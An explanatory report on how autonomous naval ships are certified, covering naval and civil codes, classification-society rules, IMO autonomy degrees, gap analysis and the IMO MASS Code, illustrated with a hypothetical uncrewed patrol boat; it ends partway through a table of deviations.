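# Safety Assurance of Autonomous Naval Ships: Reusing Conventional Codes and Assuring What Autonomy Adds

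## How naval ships are certified and what autonomy adds

An autonomous naval ship is a warship or naval boat on which software does work that a crew would otherwise do, above all keeping a lookout, steering and staying clear of other vessels. The Royal Navy's are so far mostly small, remotely controlled boats, but it wants larger ones that can navigate with little or no human oversight. Safety assurance is the work of showing that such a vessel is safe enough before it goes to sea. For crewed warships, engineers have an established method that relies on surveys, trials, crew training and rules drawn from a long history of accidents. Much of this also applies to a ship with nobody aboard, because a hull floats or sinks in the same way whoever is steering. The difficulty is in assuring the work the crew used to do, and judging its size requires looking first at how crewed ships are assured.

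### From merchant ship to warship

Merchant ships sail under conventions that governments negotiate at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. SOLAS, the convention on the Safety of Life at Sea, covers how ships are built and equipped so that they are unlikely to be lost and, if something goes wrong, stay afloat long enough for people to get off. The COLREGs of 1972 are the rules for avoiding collisions, including which ship gives way, which lights to show and how to keep a lookout. Classification societies such as Lloyd's Register and DNV supplement the conventions with detailed technical rules for structure, machinery and wiring, and send surveyors to check that ships meet them.

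Warships are exempt from SOLAS, but in Britain all defence shipping must still achieve outcomes at least as good as those SOLAS describes, according to the Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024). The regulator is a branch of the Ministry of Defence's own safety authority. Its *Defence maritime regulations*, whose 2026 edition took effect in January, apply the same test generally, requiring safety management with results at least as good as those civil law would produce.

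A navy therefore needs rules that make ships with unusual jobs as safe as merchant ships. Oliver's *Charting the Course* (2024) describes naval codes as descendants of commercial ones with a "military delta" added. The military delta is the set of requirements that a naval code has and its commercial equivalent lacks, such as those on weapons or on surviving a hit. In the rules of the Australian Naval Classification Authority (2024), for example, the top goals cover operational effect and damage under threat, which the owner of a container ship seldom has to consider. Certifiers use the term routinely. Bain's *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy* (2025) tabulates the British choices of standard for vessels from pleasure boats to warships, and lists a civil baseline plus "Military Deltas" for auxiliaries and patrol vessels.

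The best-known naval code is the Naval Ship Code, a NATO standard for surface ships other than nuclear-powered ones. NATO's *Naval Ship Code* (2014) is based on IMO conventions and benchmarked against them. According to the summary in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the navies that wrote the code searched SOLAS for the hazards behind its requirements and restated them as goals, functional objectives and performance requirements. They deliberately avoided prescribing designs. A naval administration can use NATO's *Naval Ship Code* (2019) to certify that a vessel is materially safe to operate. A sister document, the Naval Boat Code, covers smaller craft.

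In Britain this administration is the Naval Authority, which the Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03* (2025), a glossary of official terms, describes as independent of the people responsible for running the ships. The Naval Authority agrees a certification strategy with the Platform Authority, the organisation that manages a ship's safety arrangements on behalf of its operator. The strategy sets out what the ship is for and which standards it will meet. Certification then takes three steps that Bain calls well established: approval of the plans, a survey of the ship itself, and trials. Under two regulations in the Defence Maritime Regulator's *DMR Regulation Compliance Matrix* (2025), no defence vessel may operate without the certificates that its strategy requires, and none may go outside the limits that its owners have established as safe, except in exceptional circumstances.

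### Goals, prescriptions and the safety case

Safety rules can be prescriptive, specifying what to build, or goal-based, specifying what to achieve. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Bishop, Penny and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a cliff, where a prescriptive rule requires a one-metre rail along the edge and a goal-based rule requires that people be kept from falling off, by whatever means. The paper is about air traffic control, but its objections to prescription also apply to ships. A builder who installs the prescribed rail has met the legal duty even if people still fall, so responsibility for safety shifts from the builder to the rule-maker. Prescriptive rules also reflect the best practice at the time they were written, so where technology changes quickly they may forbid a better solution.

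This freedom makes compliance harder to check. An inspector can check a rail with a tape measure, but has to be persuaded that a goal has been met. Bishop and colleagues insist that a system must be safe and that the regulator must also have explicit evidence that it is. That evidence is usually presented in a safety case, which the Defence Maritime Regulator describes as a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for the safety of a system when people use it for a particular purpose and in particular conditions. A safety case for a boat in sheltered water therefore does not show that the same boat is safe in an Atlantic gale.

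A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, the claim might be that a boat will stay afloat with one compartment flooded. The argument is that a recognised method of calculation shows enough buoyancy and stability in that condition. The calculation is what Bishop and colleagues would call direct evidence. The case also needs backing evidence, their term for reasons to trust the calculation, such as that the weights match the boat as built and the naval architect is competent. For the most safety-critical functions, they also want a separate, independent argument for the same claim, because any single line of evidence may not be strong enough to support the level of safety claimed.

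A designer can satisfy a goal in the Naval Ship Code either by meeting a suitable current technical standard or by making a safety argument from risk assessment. For a hull, meeting a standard is quicker. This works because, as Baker and Balfour point out in *Certifying for Operate Safely*, there are centuries of data on what is safe for crewed ships. There is very little such data for software that steers a ship. A goal-based code can accommodate this software, which a prescriptive one might not, and standards for it are beginning to appear. But those standards are based on hardly any accident history, so designers have to rely much more on the safety argument.

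### Safe to Operate and Operate Safely

British naval practice divides the safety argument in two. The Platform Authority argues for *Safe to Operate*, the claim that the vessel's design and condition are sound within its agreed limits. The Royal Navy, as operator, argues for *Operate Safely*, the claim that people, training and procedures together keep the activity safe in the circumstances at the time. *Introduction to the Defence Seaworthiness Program* (2025), from the Australian Department of Defence, makes the same division.

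On a crewed frigate, it is easy to distinguish a fault in the ship, such as a jammed rudder, from a failure of training, such as an officer of the watch misreading a crossing ferry. The navy has an organisation, Flag Officer Sea Training, to assure it that ship and crew can work safely together. If software replaces the officer, misreading the ferry becomes a fault in the ship. Baker and Balfour ask how anyone would put a machine through sea training.

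NavyX's Autonomous Pacific 24 (APAC24) is a standard naval boat with an autonomy package added. In October 2023 the Naval Authority certified it to run under remote control with nobody aboard, for experiments in limited areas. The Platform Authority found that, with nobody aboard, it was responsible for the danger to others on the water, which the operator had managed while people were aboard. Yet the operator controlled the measures that do most to reduce that danger, such as keeping the boat inside a controlled area with a geofence (a virtual boundary). The Platform Authority could properly vouch only for an emergency stop that shuts off the automation when the radio link fails or the operator gives the command.

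Baker and Balfour think its responsibility should end about there, and that the operator should remain responsible for knowing when to use the stop. This is persuasive for a boat under remote control, but less so once software picks the course, because there may then be no operator who could react in time. Bain, writing from inside the Naval Authority, accepts that the split "becomes different" but does not say how responsibility should then be divided.

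### The autonomy delta

Emergency stops, computer hardware and environmental testing already have well-founded rules and methods that an assurance team can use as they stand, so Oliver sees no need for an entirely new rulebook for autonomous ships. That leaves "the novel parts and a whole system view". Oliver calls this difficult remainder the "autonomy delta", by analogy with the military delta. Oliver does not formally define the term, but uses it to mean the part of a ship's safety assurance that existing codes do not cover because software now does what a crew did.

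The Defence Maritime Regulator had settled on a similar division. It expects an autonomous vessel to follow the existing rules for a vessel of comparable size and use, with a "small subset" of additional requirements specific to autonomy. Mature rules cover an autopilot, which holds a course that somebody has chosen, but software that decides on a manoeuvre and carries it out does not fit the existing framework.

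"Small" here refers to the number of requirements, not the effort involved. The number also grows when the rest of the ship is considered. Oliver's paper is about navigation, but it mentions a significant gap in engine-room watchkeeping, machinery reliability and fuel management. An engine that satisfies every class rule may still have depended on an engineer to hear a bearing begin to fail. *Unmanned and autonomous maritime* (Howard, Chilcott and Parkin, 2020) had already made the general point that modern marine technologies have safety cases that depend on the presence and expertise of human operators. The autonomy delta is therefore spread across every place where a code relied on a person, sometimes without mentioning one, which is why Oliver's phrase covers the whole system as well as the novel parts.

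At the same conference, Baker and Balfour used a very similar term with a different meaning. Their "autonomy certification delta" is the extra evidence that certifiers demand for an uncrewed vessel compared with a crewed one. They note that a Type 23 frigate can carry more than 120 people at over 20 knots in conditions up to sea state 9, on general military operations. APAC24 may run without a crew only for experiments with autonomy in one predefined area. A crewed ship's statement of purpose mostly lists what the ship will do, whereas certifiers want a detailed account of what an uncrewed boat will *not* do. They also want far more evidence on cyber security, including proof that the team can make the boat harmless if an attacker permanently takes control. Baker and Balfour attribute these demands to a lack of trust, and they ask whether regulators are setting standards that no crewed vessel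 would have to meet.

How safe a vessel must be is a separate question from how much proof a certifier may ask for. The Defence Maritime Regulator judges safety by equivalence: where an autonomous vessel cannot comply with a rule directly, it must meet the rule's intent at least as well as a conventional crewed vessel would. On paper, this is the same safety standard. The regulator warns that equivalence may take more evaluation and evidence, which is to be expected when a frigate's officers have years of training and examinations behind them and the software has had only a few seasons of trials. Baker and Balfour, who have both worked on the side that has to produce the evidence, argue convincingly that more of it is demanded for autonomous vessels, but their examples do not establish that the required level of safety is higher. They also complain, with better grounds, that regulators came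 to watch APAC24's demonstrations without specific criteria for what would satisfy them, so the team could not know how much evidence would be enough.

### The three boxes, and a hypothetical boat

The example used from here on is a hypothetical 20-metre naval patrol boat. Its builder adapted an existing crewed design to operate without a crew. The boat patrols the approaches to a naval base day and night at up to 20 knots, among ferries, yachts and fishing boats. An AI-based navigation system sets its course and speed using radar, cameras and a receiver for AIS, the radio signals in which ships report their identity and position. A supervisor ashore watches and can take control as long as the radio link works. Maintainers come aboard in harbour. The boat carries no weapons.

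Oliver draws this kind of system as three boxes in a row. The first receives sensor data, the second is a decision engine that uses logic or AI to choose an action, and the third sends control commands to the engines and rudder. Assuring the whole system requires assuring each box.

The decision engine gets most of the attention because it contains the AI. Oliver's paper concentrates on it and proposes to test it largely in simulation, but warns that looking at it in isolation is "a dangerous focus". Suppose the patrol boat's decision engine gives way correctly in ten thousand test encounters, all with clean inputs chosen by the testers. A knock in harbour then pushes the camera mount three degrees out of line, so a yacht one nautical mile away appears some 97 metres to one side of its true position. If the engine relies on the camera and plans to pass at 150 metres, the real gap may be nearer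 50. The tests would not have marked this as a mistake, because the engine responded correctly to the position it was given.

Problems can also arise when the engine's commands are carried out. Suppose the engine orders a hard turn, but the steering gear, which met its own standard, takes ten seconds longer to respond than the software's designers allowed for. At 20 knots, the boat travels about another 100 metres on its old heading during that delay and may hit the yacht, even though every component passed its test.

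Testing the three boxes separately would not fully solve this problem, because they affect each other. Oliver's example is a decision that creates a demand on a sensor. On the patrol boat, if the decision engine cannot identify a faint contact with confidence, it might turn the boat for a better look, which changes what the radar and cameras pick up next. Oliver concludes that significant work on the inputs has to come before any useful work on the decision engine. People on a bridge also notice, or should notice, when an instrument is not reading right, and they allow for it. None of the boxes obviously replaces this habit. Oliver asks how a computer could notice such a fault and then deal with it, and has no ready answer.

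### How autonomous is it?

How much of this applies to a given vessel depends on how much its software decides. The common yardstick is a scale of four degrees that the IMO drew up while reviewing its conventions, some years before its 2026 code for autonomous cargo ships. Bain gives the definitions, which come to this:

| IMO degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers aboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crew, with automated processes and decision support; some operations may at times run unsupervised | Yes, ready to take control |
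| 2 | People at another location | Yes, available to take control |
| 3 | People at another location | No |
| 4 | The ship's own operating system, which makes decisions and determines actions by itself | Not specified |

The scale combines who makes the decisions with whether anyone is aboard, but a ship can operate at the highest degree and still carry a crew. Baker and Balfour cite a vessel in the US Navy's Ghost Fleet Overlord programme that travelled 4,421 nautical miles, 98 per cent of it at degree 4, with six crew members living aboard.

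Other scales of autonomy also exist. Howard and colleagues found that Lloyd's Register alone had two, one with seven levels for unmanned systems and one with six for "digital ships". They feared that the lack of a common scale would hold back acceptance of autonomous vessels, and wanted the maritime world to agree on one, as the car industry had. Two years later, the European Defence Agency (2022) used its own five methods of control, which were "operated", "directed", "delegated", "monitored" and "autonomous".

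Britain's Defence Maritime Regulator uses the IMO degrees of autonomy but adds levels of control for vessels with nobody aboard. It considers these levels alongside distance and communications. A boat within sight of its operator needs less assurance than one beyond the horizon, and more is needed as the software takes over more functions or the communications link gets weaker. Bain adds that different functions on one vessel can have different degrees of autonomy. Navigation must comply with the COLREGs. The law of armed conflict limits how far a navy can automate the firing of weapons, while machinery, damage control and energy supply could become highly automated without raising the same objection.

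The hypothetical patrol boat's degree of autonomy would vary by function and over time. Its navigation is at degree 4 in open water and drops to degree 3 in the harbour entrance, where the supervisor ashore takes the helm. Its engines and pumps run automatically throughout. A certifier would learn little from the label "a degree 4 boat", because they need to know which function is at which degree, in what waters, and what happens there when the link to the supervisor fails.

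## What compliance with existing rules proves

The patrol boat's builder starts from a crewed design that already meets a small-craft code, and wants to reuse as much of that work as possible. Compliance with a code is good evidence about the parts of the boat that have not changed, but much weaker evidence about the software, even when the certificate has "unmanned" in its title. This follows from how goal-based codes connect a technical standard to a claim about safety.

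### From goal to certificate

The International Naval Safety Association (INSA) has managed the Naval Ship Code since NATO disbanded the team that wrote it. The code has three parts. Part 1 contains the requirements, with a chapter for each technical area, such as structure or stability. Each chapter has a single goal. Functional objectives break the goal down into things the ship must be able to do, and performance requirements turn those into checkable criteria. Part 2 offers solutions. *Naval Ship Code Compliance*, from the American classification society ABS, describes these as detailed requirements such as standards and class rules. Part 3 gives the background and is the longest, with 468 pages in the 2017 edition compared with 274 for Part 2. The Australian Department of Defence's *Division 3 Ship Rules* have the same three parts.

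Lloyd's Register's *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017) has a similar structure, which its stability chapter illustrates. The chapter's goal is enough buoyancy, stability and watertightness for safe operation in all reasonably foreseeable conditions. One functional objective is adequate stability to avoid capsizing. One performance requirement is that the craft returns upright once whatever made it heel has gone. The code does not prescribe a solution, so the designer has to find one, such as a class rule with a standard stability calculation. Testers then check the designer's assumptions with an inclining test, in which they shift known weights across the deck of the finished boat and measure how far it leans.

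If a vessel meets each performance requirement, its owner can argue that it meets the goal, provided the requirements together cover everything that could defeat the goal. For capsizing they very probably do, because people have long experience of ships capsizing. Nobody can be as confident about the requirements for a decision engine. The hazards in the Naval Ship Code come from SOLAS, a convention for ships with officers on the bridge, and they do not include a camera mistaking a kayak for a wave.

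A Naval Ship Safety Certificate is also subject to the navy's own operating practices. According to NATO, the code covers peacetime and maritime security work, including foreseeable damage. It does not cover combat, but a naval administration can extend a certificate to include it. The owner supplies the evidence and the administration verifies it. NATO also requires every decision that affects compliance to be recorded, and the record to be kept for the life of the ship.

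Seawork's *Built for Mission, Certified for Safety* explains that the Naval Boat Code applies the same approach to naval craft under 24 metres. In the certification process, which Bain reproduces as a diagram, the owner states what the boat is for in a concept of operations and draws up a standards plan listing the technical standards that will satisfy the code. The parties agree on these standards and adjust them where they do not fit. Assessors then examine the results and the boat's technical file before the administration issues a safety certificate.

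### Adding autonomy to a known boat

In Britain, the Naval Authority accepts INSA's codes as a way to comply with its own rules. Bain describes much the same process for an autonomous vessel, with autonomy treated as an addition to a boat that everybody already understands.

The owner registers the vessel with the Defence Maritime Regulator and writes the certification strategy, which names a *foundation standard*, the established code that serves as the vessel's safety baseline. The right choice depends on what the vessel will do, so the owner has to settle its purpose early. Australia's navy also defines a vessel's purpose before choosing standards. Its form for describing a new vessel, the Australian Department of Defence's *Division 1 Part 1 Annex B* (2024), requires enough detail about the vessel's roles to select standards and complete the design. The natural foundation for the patrol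 boat is the Naval Boat Code, which British owners have chosen more often than any other.

The owner then adds *special features*, which are functions beyond the foundation standard that need their own requirements and evidence. Crewed boats have them too, and the Australian form gives beaching and bulk fuel storage as examples. Bain treats autonomous navigation as another special feature because a familiar foundation lets people concentrate their effort on the autonomy. Lloyd's Register has adopted the same arrangement for its Grey Boat Code, which covers small craft in government service. Lloyd's Register's *Update to Grey Boat Code aligns with latest commercial and naval standards* describes the 2026 edition as the foundation, to which special functions from the Naval Boat Code are added. InterManager's *Lloyd's Register updates Grey Boat Code* adds that owners of unmanned vessels use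 the Grey Boat Code together with the Lloyd's Register code for unmanned craft.

Some requirements in the foundation standard will no longer fit. *Tailoring* is the recorded and justified removal or change of such a requirement. Bain wants it to start from the function behind the requirement, and where a person used to perform that function, the designer may have to develop an equivalent. Suppose the patrol boat's crewed version needed a liferaft and a clear view forward from the helm. The liferaft was for saving the crew, so with nobody aboard at sea the builder can reasonably argue for deleting it. The clear view let the helmsman see other boats. The builder can delete the window, but the cameras and radar must then detect other boats at least as well as the helmsman did.

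For now, the Naval Authority restricts tailoring with two working assumptions. A vessel that is a hazard to other mariners must comply with the COLREGs and have a competent coxswain watching over it. The standards that protect life should apply whenever a person aboard is at risk, even a maintainer on a normally uncrewed boat. Where there is no risk to life, designs can differ greatly from a crewed boat's. Bain mentions lightweight structures and filling the interior with low-oxygen air to reduce the risk of fire.

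The safety case then has to justify the choice of standards and the extent of the tailoring. Owners record the tailoring in the project's standards database or management plan, in the certification strategy, and in the classification society's tailoring document if there is one. The Naval Authority may also note significant deviations in the certification. By mid-2025 it had used this flexibility to certify more than 50 boats at degree 3, so the method works as a procedure for remotely controlled boats.

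### How much autonomy each foundation allows

The Naval Authority sorts vessels into *ship regimes*, which run from pleasure boats and workboats under civil rules to warships. The regime largely settles the foundation standard, and with it the highest degree of autonomy that an owner can apply for. Bain gives these limits:

| Vessel | Foundation standard | Highest IMO degree |
|---|---|---|
| Regime 0 or 1a boat | Workboat Code Edition 3, with limited scope for tailoring | 3 |
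| Regime 0 or 1 ship | UK domestic, special purpose ship or SOLAS rules | 2, as it is likely to need a crew |
| Regime 1b or 2 boat | Naval Boat Code, plus one or more special features | 4, according to evidence |
| Regime 2 or 3 ship | Naval Ship Code, plus special features and possibly parts of SOLAS or other standards | 4, according to evidence |

The Workboat Code is a civil code from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency for working craft under 24 metres. Its third edition came into force in December 2023. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *New Workboat Code Includes Remotely Operated Unmanned Vessels for First Time* (2024), earlier editions did not specifically address remotely operated unmanned vessels. The new provisions cover only *remotely operated* craft, which fits the ceiling of degree 3. There is little experience with these provisions yet. According to its *Leading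 the way in unmanned marine systems*, Lloyd's Register became the first body authorised to certify vessels under them in 2025 and certified the first one, ACUA Ocean's *Pioneer*, that August.

The naval codes allow more autonomy than the civil ones because they leave the technical solution open and allow more tailoring, not necessarily because the hulls are any better. An owner with a good enough argument can propose almost anything, and "according to evidence" means that the degree of autonomy allowed depends on that argument. If a builder certified one of two identical patrol boats under the civil boat code and the other under the Naval Boat Code, the owner of the second could make a case for degree 4 based on cleared water, demonstrated performance or simulation, but the code would not supply any part of that case.

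Size also affects the choice of code. Both boat codes stop at 24 metres, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood reported in 2026 that its clients were working on uncrewed vessels of up to nearly 40 metres. A 30-metre version of the patrol boat with the same decision engine would probably need a ship code as its foundation, with new structural and stability work, but this would not strengthen the evidence about the engine.

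### Class rules for autonomy

Owners can get established rules for the special feature itself from the classification societies. The Lloyd's Register code of 2017 is one of the older sets, and nothing has replaced it. Lloyd's Register still certifies vessels to it and generally recommends combining it with Workboat Code certification. The 2017 code has eight technical chapters, which cover structure, stability, control, electrical systems, navigation, propulsion and manoeuvring, fire, and auxiliary systems. It does not cover operator training or the risks from mission equipment.

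The owner begins with a concept of operations. Each system on the craft then gets an integrity level based on how its failure would affect people, the surroundings and the mission. The level is high if the consequences would be unacceptable, medium if they would be acceptable with mitigation, and low if acceptable without it. Higher levels get more thorough checks. A verification plan explains how the builder will meet each performance requirement and demonstrate this to Lloyd's Register.

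The requirements closest to the decision engine are in the chapter on control. An autonomous control system must react to other vessels and moving objects. Operators must be able to override it within a suitable time, and the system must fail to a safe state if it departs from normal operation. Every operator's console needs an emergency control that works through an independent system.

*Safety of Autonomous Shipping*, by the Lloyd's Register engineers James, Chaplow and Palmer, described how this had gone after five years. They sort a craft's components into red, amber and green by technological maturity, readiness for operation and quality of integration. Red components get a full risk assessment and the most testing. The concept of operations can greatly reduce this work. For example, a small, slow craft under supervision may not need high-integrity steering, because it cannot become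 much of a hazard and somebody can quickly recover it. The patrol boat, doing 20 knots among ferries, could not expect this concession. James and colleagues admit that the sorting is subjective and has led to "some interesting discussions with regulators".

They also found problems that a marine engineer or navigator would have spotted early. Some developers had programmed the controls to hold a set speed through the water instead of a set engine speed, so the engines kept surging and slowing. Some had written collision-avoidance algorithms without proper advice from skilled navigators. Others may have tested only in good weather with sensors in good condition. An outside assessor who knows boats is evidently useful, regardless of the final certificate.

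But most of the craft that Lloyd's Register had certified by then were remotely controlled or closely supervised. Their safety usually depended on independent emergency stops and other separate means of taking control. The three engineers acknowledge that this let them avoid some of the harder questions about autonomy. In 2022 they held that developers could not use machine learning in safety-critical systems because no formal process existed for verifying it. Certificates from those years are therefore reasonable evidence about remote control, but hardly any evidence about an AI-based decision engine.

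The Norwegian classification society DNV took a different approach with its AROS (Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships) notations, which are labels a classed ship can earn in addition to its basic class. According to Vogler, Sames and colleagues at DNV, early projects qualified each technology case by case, which led to inconsistent views of what was safe enough and a lot of extra engineering. The AROS notations took effect in January 2025 and add functional requirements to the earlier risk assessments, as DNV explained at their launch. They also cover the remote operation centre and the communications link, according to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*.

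The AROS notations cover four groups of functions: navigation (NAV), engineering (ENG), operations (OPS) and safety (SAFE). For each group the owner wants certified, the notation lists one or more modes of operation (remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy) and the location of control (on board, off the ship or a hybrid of the two). DNV gives the example of a ship with the notations AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) and AROS-ENG(RC,HC). Its navigation system offers decision support (DS) on some parts of a voyage and supervised autonomy (SA) on others, and people can control its machinery remotely (RC). In both notations, HC means that control is hybrid, shared between the crew and operators elsewhere.

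The patrol boat's navigation notation would list an autonomous mode and remote control, with control off the ship. It would not show where each mode applies or how the boat performs in it, so the certifier would also need the concept of operations and the test results.

### A boat that stops when told to

The boat in the Royal Navy's APAC24 project needed a Workboat Code certificate for conventional matters such as structure and stability, and a Lloyd's Register unmanned systems certificate for the rest. Baker and Balfour report that the Lloyd's Register certificate concentrated on basic functions, such as whether the vessel starts and stops on command. It did not cover stopping distances or the distance at which the boat could positively identify another object. They write that many naval certification bodies would therefore not accept such a certificate as significant evidence, although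 it would still be useful.

This is a serious gap. Suppose the patrol boat is doing 20 knots when a kayak appears ahead and there is no room to turn. Its cameras detect the kayak at 150 metres. The boat travels 51 metres in the five seconds the decision engine takes to confirm the detection and order a stop, then needs another 120 metres to stop. It hits the kayak about 20 metres before it would have stopped. Yet it would pass separate tests of detection and stopping, because it detected the kayak and stopped when ordered to. If the certifier had these distances, the remedy might be as simple as a speed limit. At 12 knots, the boat would travel only 31 metres in those five seconds and would need much less than 120 metres to stop.

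On paper, the Lloyd's Register code is more demanding than Baker and Balfour's summary suggests. Its navigation chapter requires a craft to detect nearby vessels "by day and night, in all weathers", monitor their speed and direction, and take whatever measures are needed to avoid a collision. That is very demanding, but the requirement includes no distance. The propulsion chapter sets no stopping distance either, and requires only that the manoeuvring system meet "the required manoeuvring requirements". Lloyd's Register left the numbers out on purpose, so that designers could meet the requirements in different ways.

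The numbers should be in the verification plan and the results of the trials that follow from it. James and colleagues report that an annexe to each certificate lists the main standards and evidence, including the concept of operations, and that some regulators already use this material in their own reviews. A naval certifier who reads only the certificate is right to give it little weight. Going through the annexe and asking for the trial results may turn up the missing numbers or reveal that nobody measured them.

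Baker and Balfour want codes to specify minimum separation and identification distances. They concede that this is hard in one code for all unmanned craft, since a figure that suits a workboat would be useless for a 300-metre container ship, and there are too few incidents to derive figures from. For now, it would be more practical to require the owner to declare and prove the distances for a particular boat at each permitted speed. This would preserve the designer's freedom and give the certifier something to check.

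Certificates can also seem to prove more than they do. Lloyd's Register has certified RNMB *Hydra*, an uncrewed mine countermeasures boat built by Atlas Elektronik UK for the Royal Navy, and presents the certificate as assurance that the vessel can support "complex operations such as mine hunting and sweeping". The certificate may well be good evidence about *Hydra* as a boat, but the code excludes risks from mission-specific equipment, so the Royal Navy still needs separate evidence for the minehunting gear.

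### When the standards are mixed

The British method saves effort because the foundation standard is already trusted. It is less clear how far that trust is justified once owners remove requirements and add others from elsewhere. Bain reports that the freedom to choose has "occasionally resulted in unusual combinations", and warns that risk assessment becomes more essential with more unusual combinations or heavier tailoring. The assessment has to show that the features are still consistent with the safety goals. Bain does not describe the combinations or say how much tailoring is too much.

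Suppose the patrol boat's builder follows Bain's suggestion and keeps the engine room low in oxygen to reduce the risk of fire, and maintainers come aboard in harbour. The Lloyd's Register code requires an "occasionally manned" craft to comply with the relevant codes for people aboard too, but its definition of the term excludes maintenance while the craft is tied up and not operating. A builder working from this definition might conclude that the crewed-boat rules do not apply. Under the Naval Authority's assumption, the standards that protect life should apply as soon as a maintainer steps aboard. The Lloyd's Register code does have its own requirements for safe access. Even so, the two sets of rules differ on whether the standards for people aboard apply during maintenance, and the difference may go unnoticed until a maintainer enters an engine room where the air cannot support life.

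Requirements can interfere with each other even when their meaning is clear. On the crewed version of the boat, the coxswain decides when to release the engine-room fire extinguisher, which usually means shutting down the engines first. With nobody aboard, the builder tailors this requirement to an automatic release. This probably improves fire protection, but a false alarm can now stop the engines in front of a ferry, leaving the decision engine unable to steer out of the way. The fire and navigation systems both comply with their standards. Neither standard requires anyone to consider what happens when the fire system disables the navigation system in a shipping lane, so someone has to consider it in a risk assessment of the whole boat.

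On a crewed boat, the coxswain made that connection by looking out of the window before pulling the handle. Bain therefore cautions that evidence and assumptions that work for crewed vessels may need reassessing when there is no crew to carry out the functions they relied on. This applies even to requirements the builder has not changed, because compliance with a rule that depended on someone being aboard shows only that the boat would be safe with that person still there.

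## Which rules assume a crew

Assurance teams use *gap analysis* to find the rules that depended on a person aboard. They read a code clause by clause and work out what a crew member did to make each requirement effective, even if the clause mentions no one. If nobody is left to do that work, there is a gap, and the team has to decide whether something else can fill it.

Rule 5 of the COLREGs, for example, requires every vessel, including warships, to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by other available means. The patrol boat has cameras, which arguably count as sight, plus radar and AIS, but it has no microphones. In fog, a 15-metre yacht under sail should sound one long blast and two short ones at least every two minutes. A coxswain with the wheelhouse door open might hear this before the yacht's fibreglass hull showed up clearly on radar, but the patrol boat has no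 way to hear it. The analyst therefore records a gap against Rule 5. The builder can add microphones and software that recognises the signals, or accept a limit that keeps the boat in harbour in thick fog.

Rule 5 plainly assumes a crew because it refers to human senses. The assumption is easier to miss in a clause that mentions only equipment, such as an alarm in the wheelhouse or a valve with a handwheel, but still needs somebody to hear the alarm or turn the wheel. No clause covers some of the crew's work, such as an engineer smelling hot oil and going to look. The team therefore also needs to list everything the crew did on an ordinary watch and in an emergency, and assign each task to a person or a system.

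### The IMO's review of its own conventions

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee finished a large gap analysis in 2021, which it called a regulatory scoping exercise. Member states volunteered to review particular treaties, and other governments commented on their drafts. For each provision, the reviewers considered all four degrees of autonomy and chose one of four answers:

- it prevents autonomous operation;
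- it applies and needs no change;
- it applies but may need amending or clarifying, or may leave a gap;
- it has no bearing on autonomous ships.

The answer can depend on the degree of autonomy. A rule that requires an officer on the bridge is no obstacle at degree 1 but completely blocks operation at degree 3. The reviewers then considered whether governments could accept an equivalent arrangement or agree on a new interpretation, whether the IMO could amend the treaty or write a new one, or whether no action was needed.

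The committee reviewed SOLAS, the COLREGs and the conventions on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, load lines, search and rescue, tonnage and containers, among others. The IMO's legal and facilitation committees reviewed their own treaties separately.

The most urgent gaps concerned people. The conventions give duties to a "master", a "crew" and a "responsible person", but it was unclear who these would be on a ship with nobody aboard. The conventions also did not settle what a remote control centre needs, or whether its operators count as seafarers. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists further gaps common to several treaties: manual operations and alarms on the bridge; jobs such as firefighting, securing cargo and maintenance; watchkeeping; search and rescue; and the information a ship has to carry.

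Amending each treaty separately would have risked answering the same question differently in each one. In 2021 IMO suggested a single goal-based instrument for all four degrees of autonomy, possibly a "MASS Code" (MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ship).

The results help a navy see where the gaps are likely to be. The Naval Ship Code has its origins in SOLAS, so its clauses on fire or watchkeeping probably have many of the same gaps. But the reviewers read merchant conventions, and a warship depends on its crew even more for some things, above all damage control, when sailors may be shoring up bulkheads and running hoses while the ship is still fighting. A navy therefore has to analyse the military differences itself. The exercise also covered ships in general, so it could not establish how serious a gap is on a particular vessel. The lack of a firefighting party matters more on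 a ship full of fuel beside a ferry terminal than on a small battery-powered boat far out at sea.

### What the MASS Code covers

The committee adopted the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. The Code is not mandatory, so its provisions use "should", but the IMO designed it to become mandatory later.

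The Code supplements SOLAS and the other conventions. It covers autonomous and remote functions only "as far as they are not adequately or fully addressed" elsewhere, so it is close to a civil version of Oliver's autonomy delta. A ship comes under the Code only when technology augments or replaces something the crew did, not merely because it has more automation. The Code then applies to that function, even if people aboard still do everything else.

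The Code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS when the flag state's administration considers compliance with other rules "impracticable or insufficient". Complying with a rule that needs a sailor to close a valve by hand is impracticable if there is no sailor. The builder can still comply with a rule that requires an audible alarm on the bridge, but compliance is insufficient if nobody is there to hear it.

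The principles in Part II of the IMO Code apply to every MASS and cover topics such as risk assessment, software, alarms, manning and maintenance. Part III has nine chapters on particular functions, including navigation, connectivity, fire and machinery, and the administration can waive chapters that are not relevant to the ship. Each chapter has a goal and functional requirements, often with "expected performances" that describe how to satisfy them. A ship can satisfy a requirement by meeting all its expected performances, or by following existing IMO rules for parts of the design and meeting the expected performances for the rest.

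Most chapters in Part III keep the existing rules and add to them. For example, a MASS should still meet all the relevant SOLAS requirements for structure and stability, but it also needs a system that continuously assesses its stability, because there may be nobody aboard to notice it starting to list. Like the 2017 Lloyd's Register code, the MASS Code mostly avoids numbers. Decisions to change course should be "timely" and operators should have "ample time" to take over. The overall standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, which is essentially the test Britain's Defence Maritime Regulator already applies.

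### The record of deviations

A ship that passes its surveys gets a MASS Safety Certificate with a record permanently attached. The record describes the concept of operations, the survey requirements, the division of tasks between people and systems, and the remote operations centres approved to work with the ship. It also includes the gap analysis, as a table of the deviations that the administration has authorised. Each row has the affected rule on the left and the deviation or alternative solution on the right. If the Code applied to the patrol boat, three rows might look like this:

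| Affected rule | Deviation or alternative solution |
|---|---|
| Lookout by sight and hearing | Cameras, radar and microphones, with the same pictures and sound available to the supervisor ashore |
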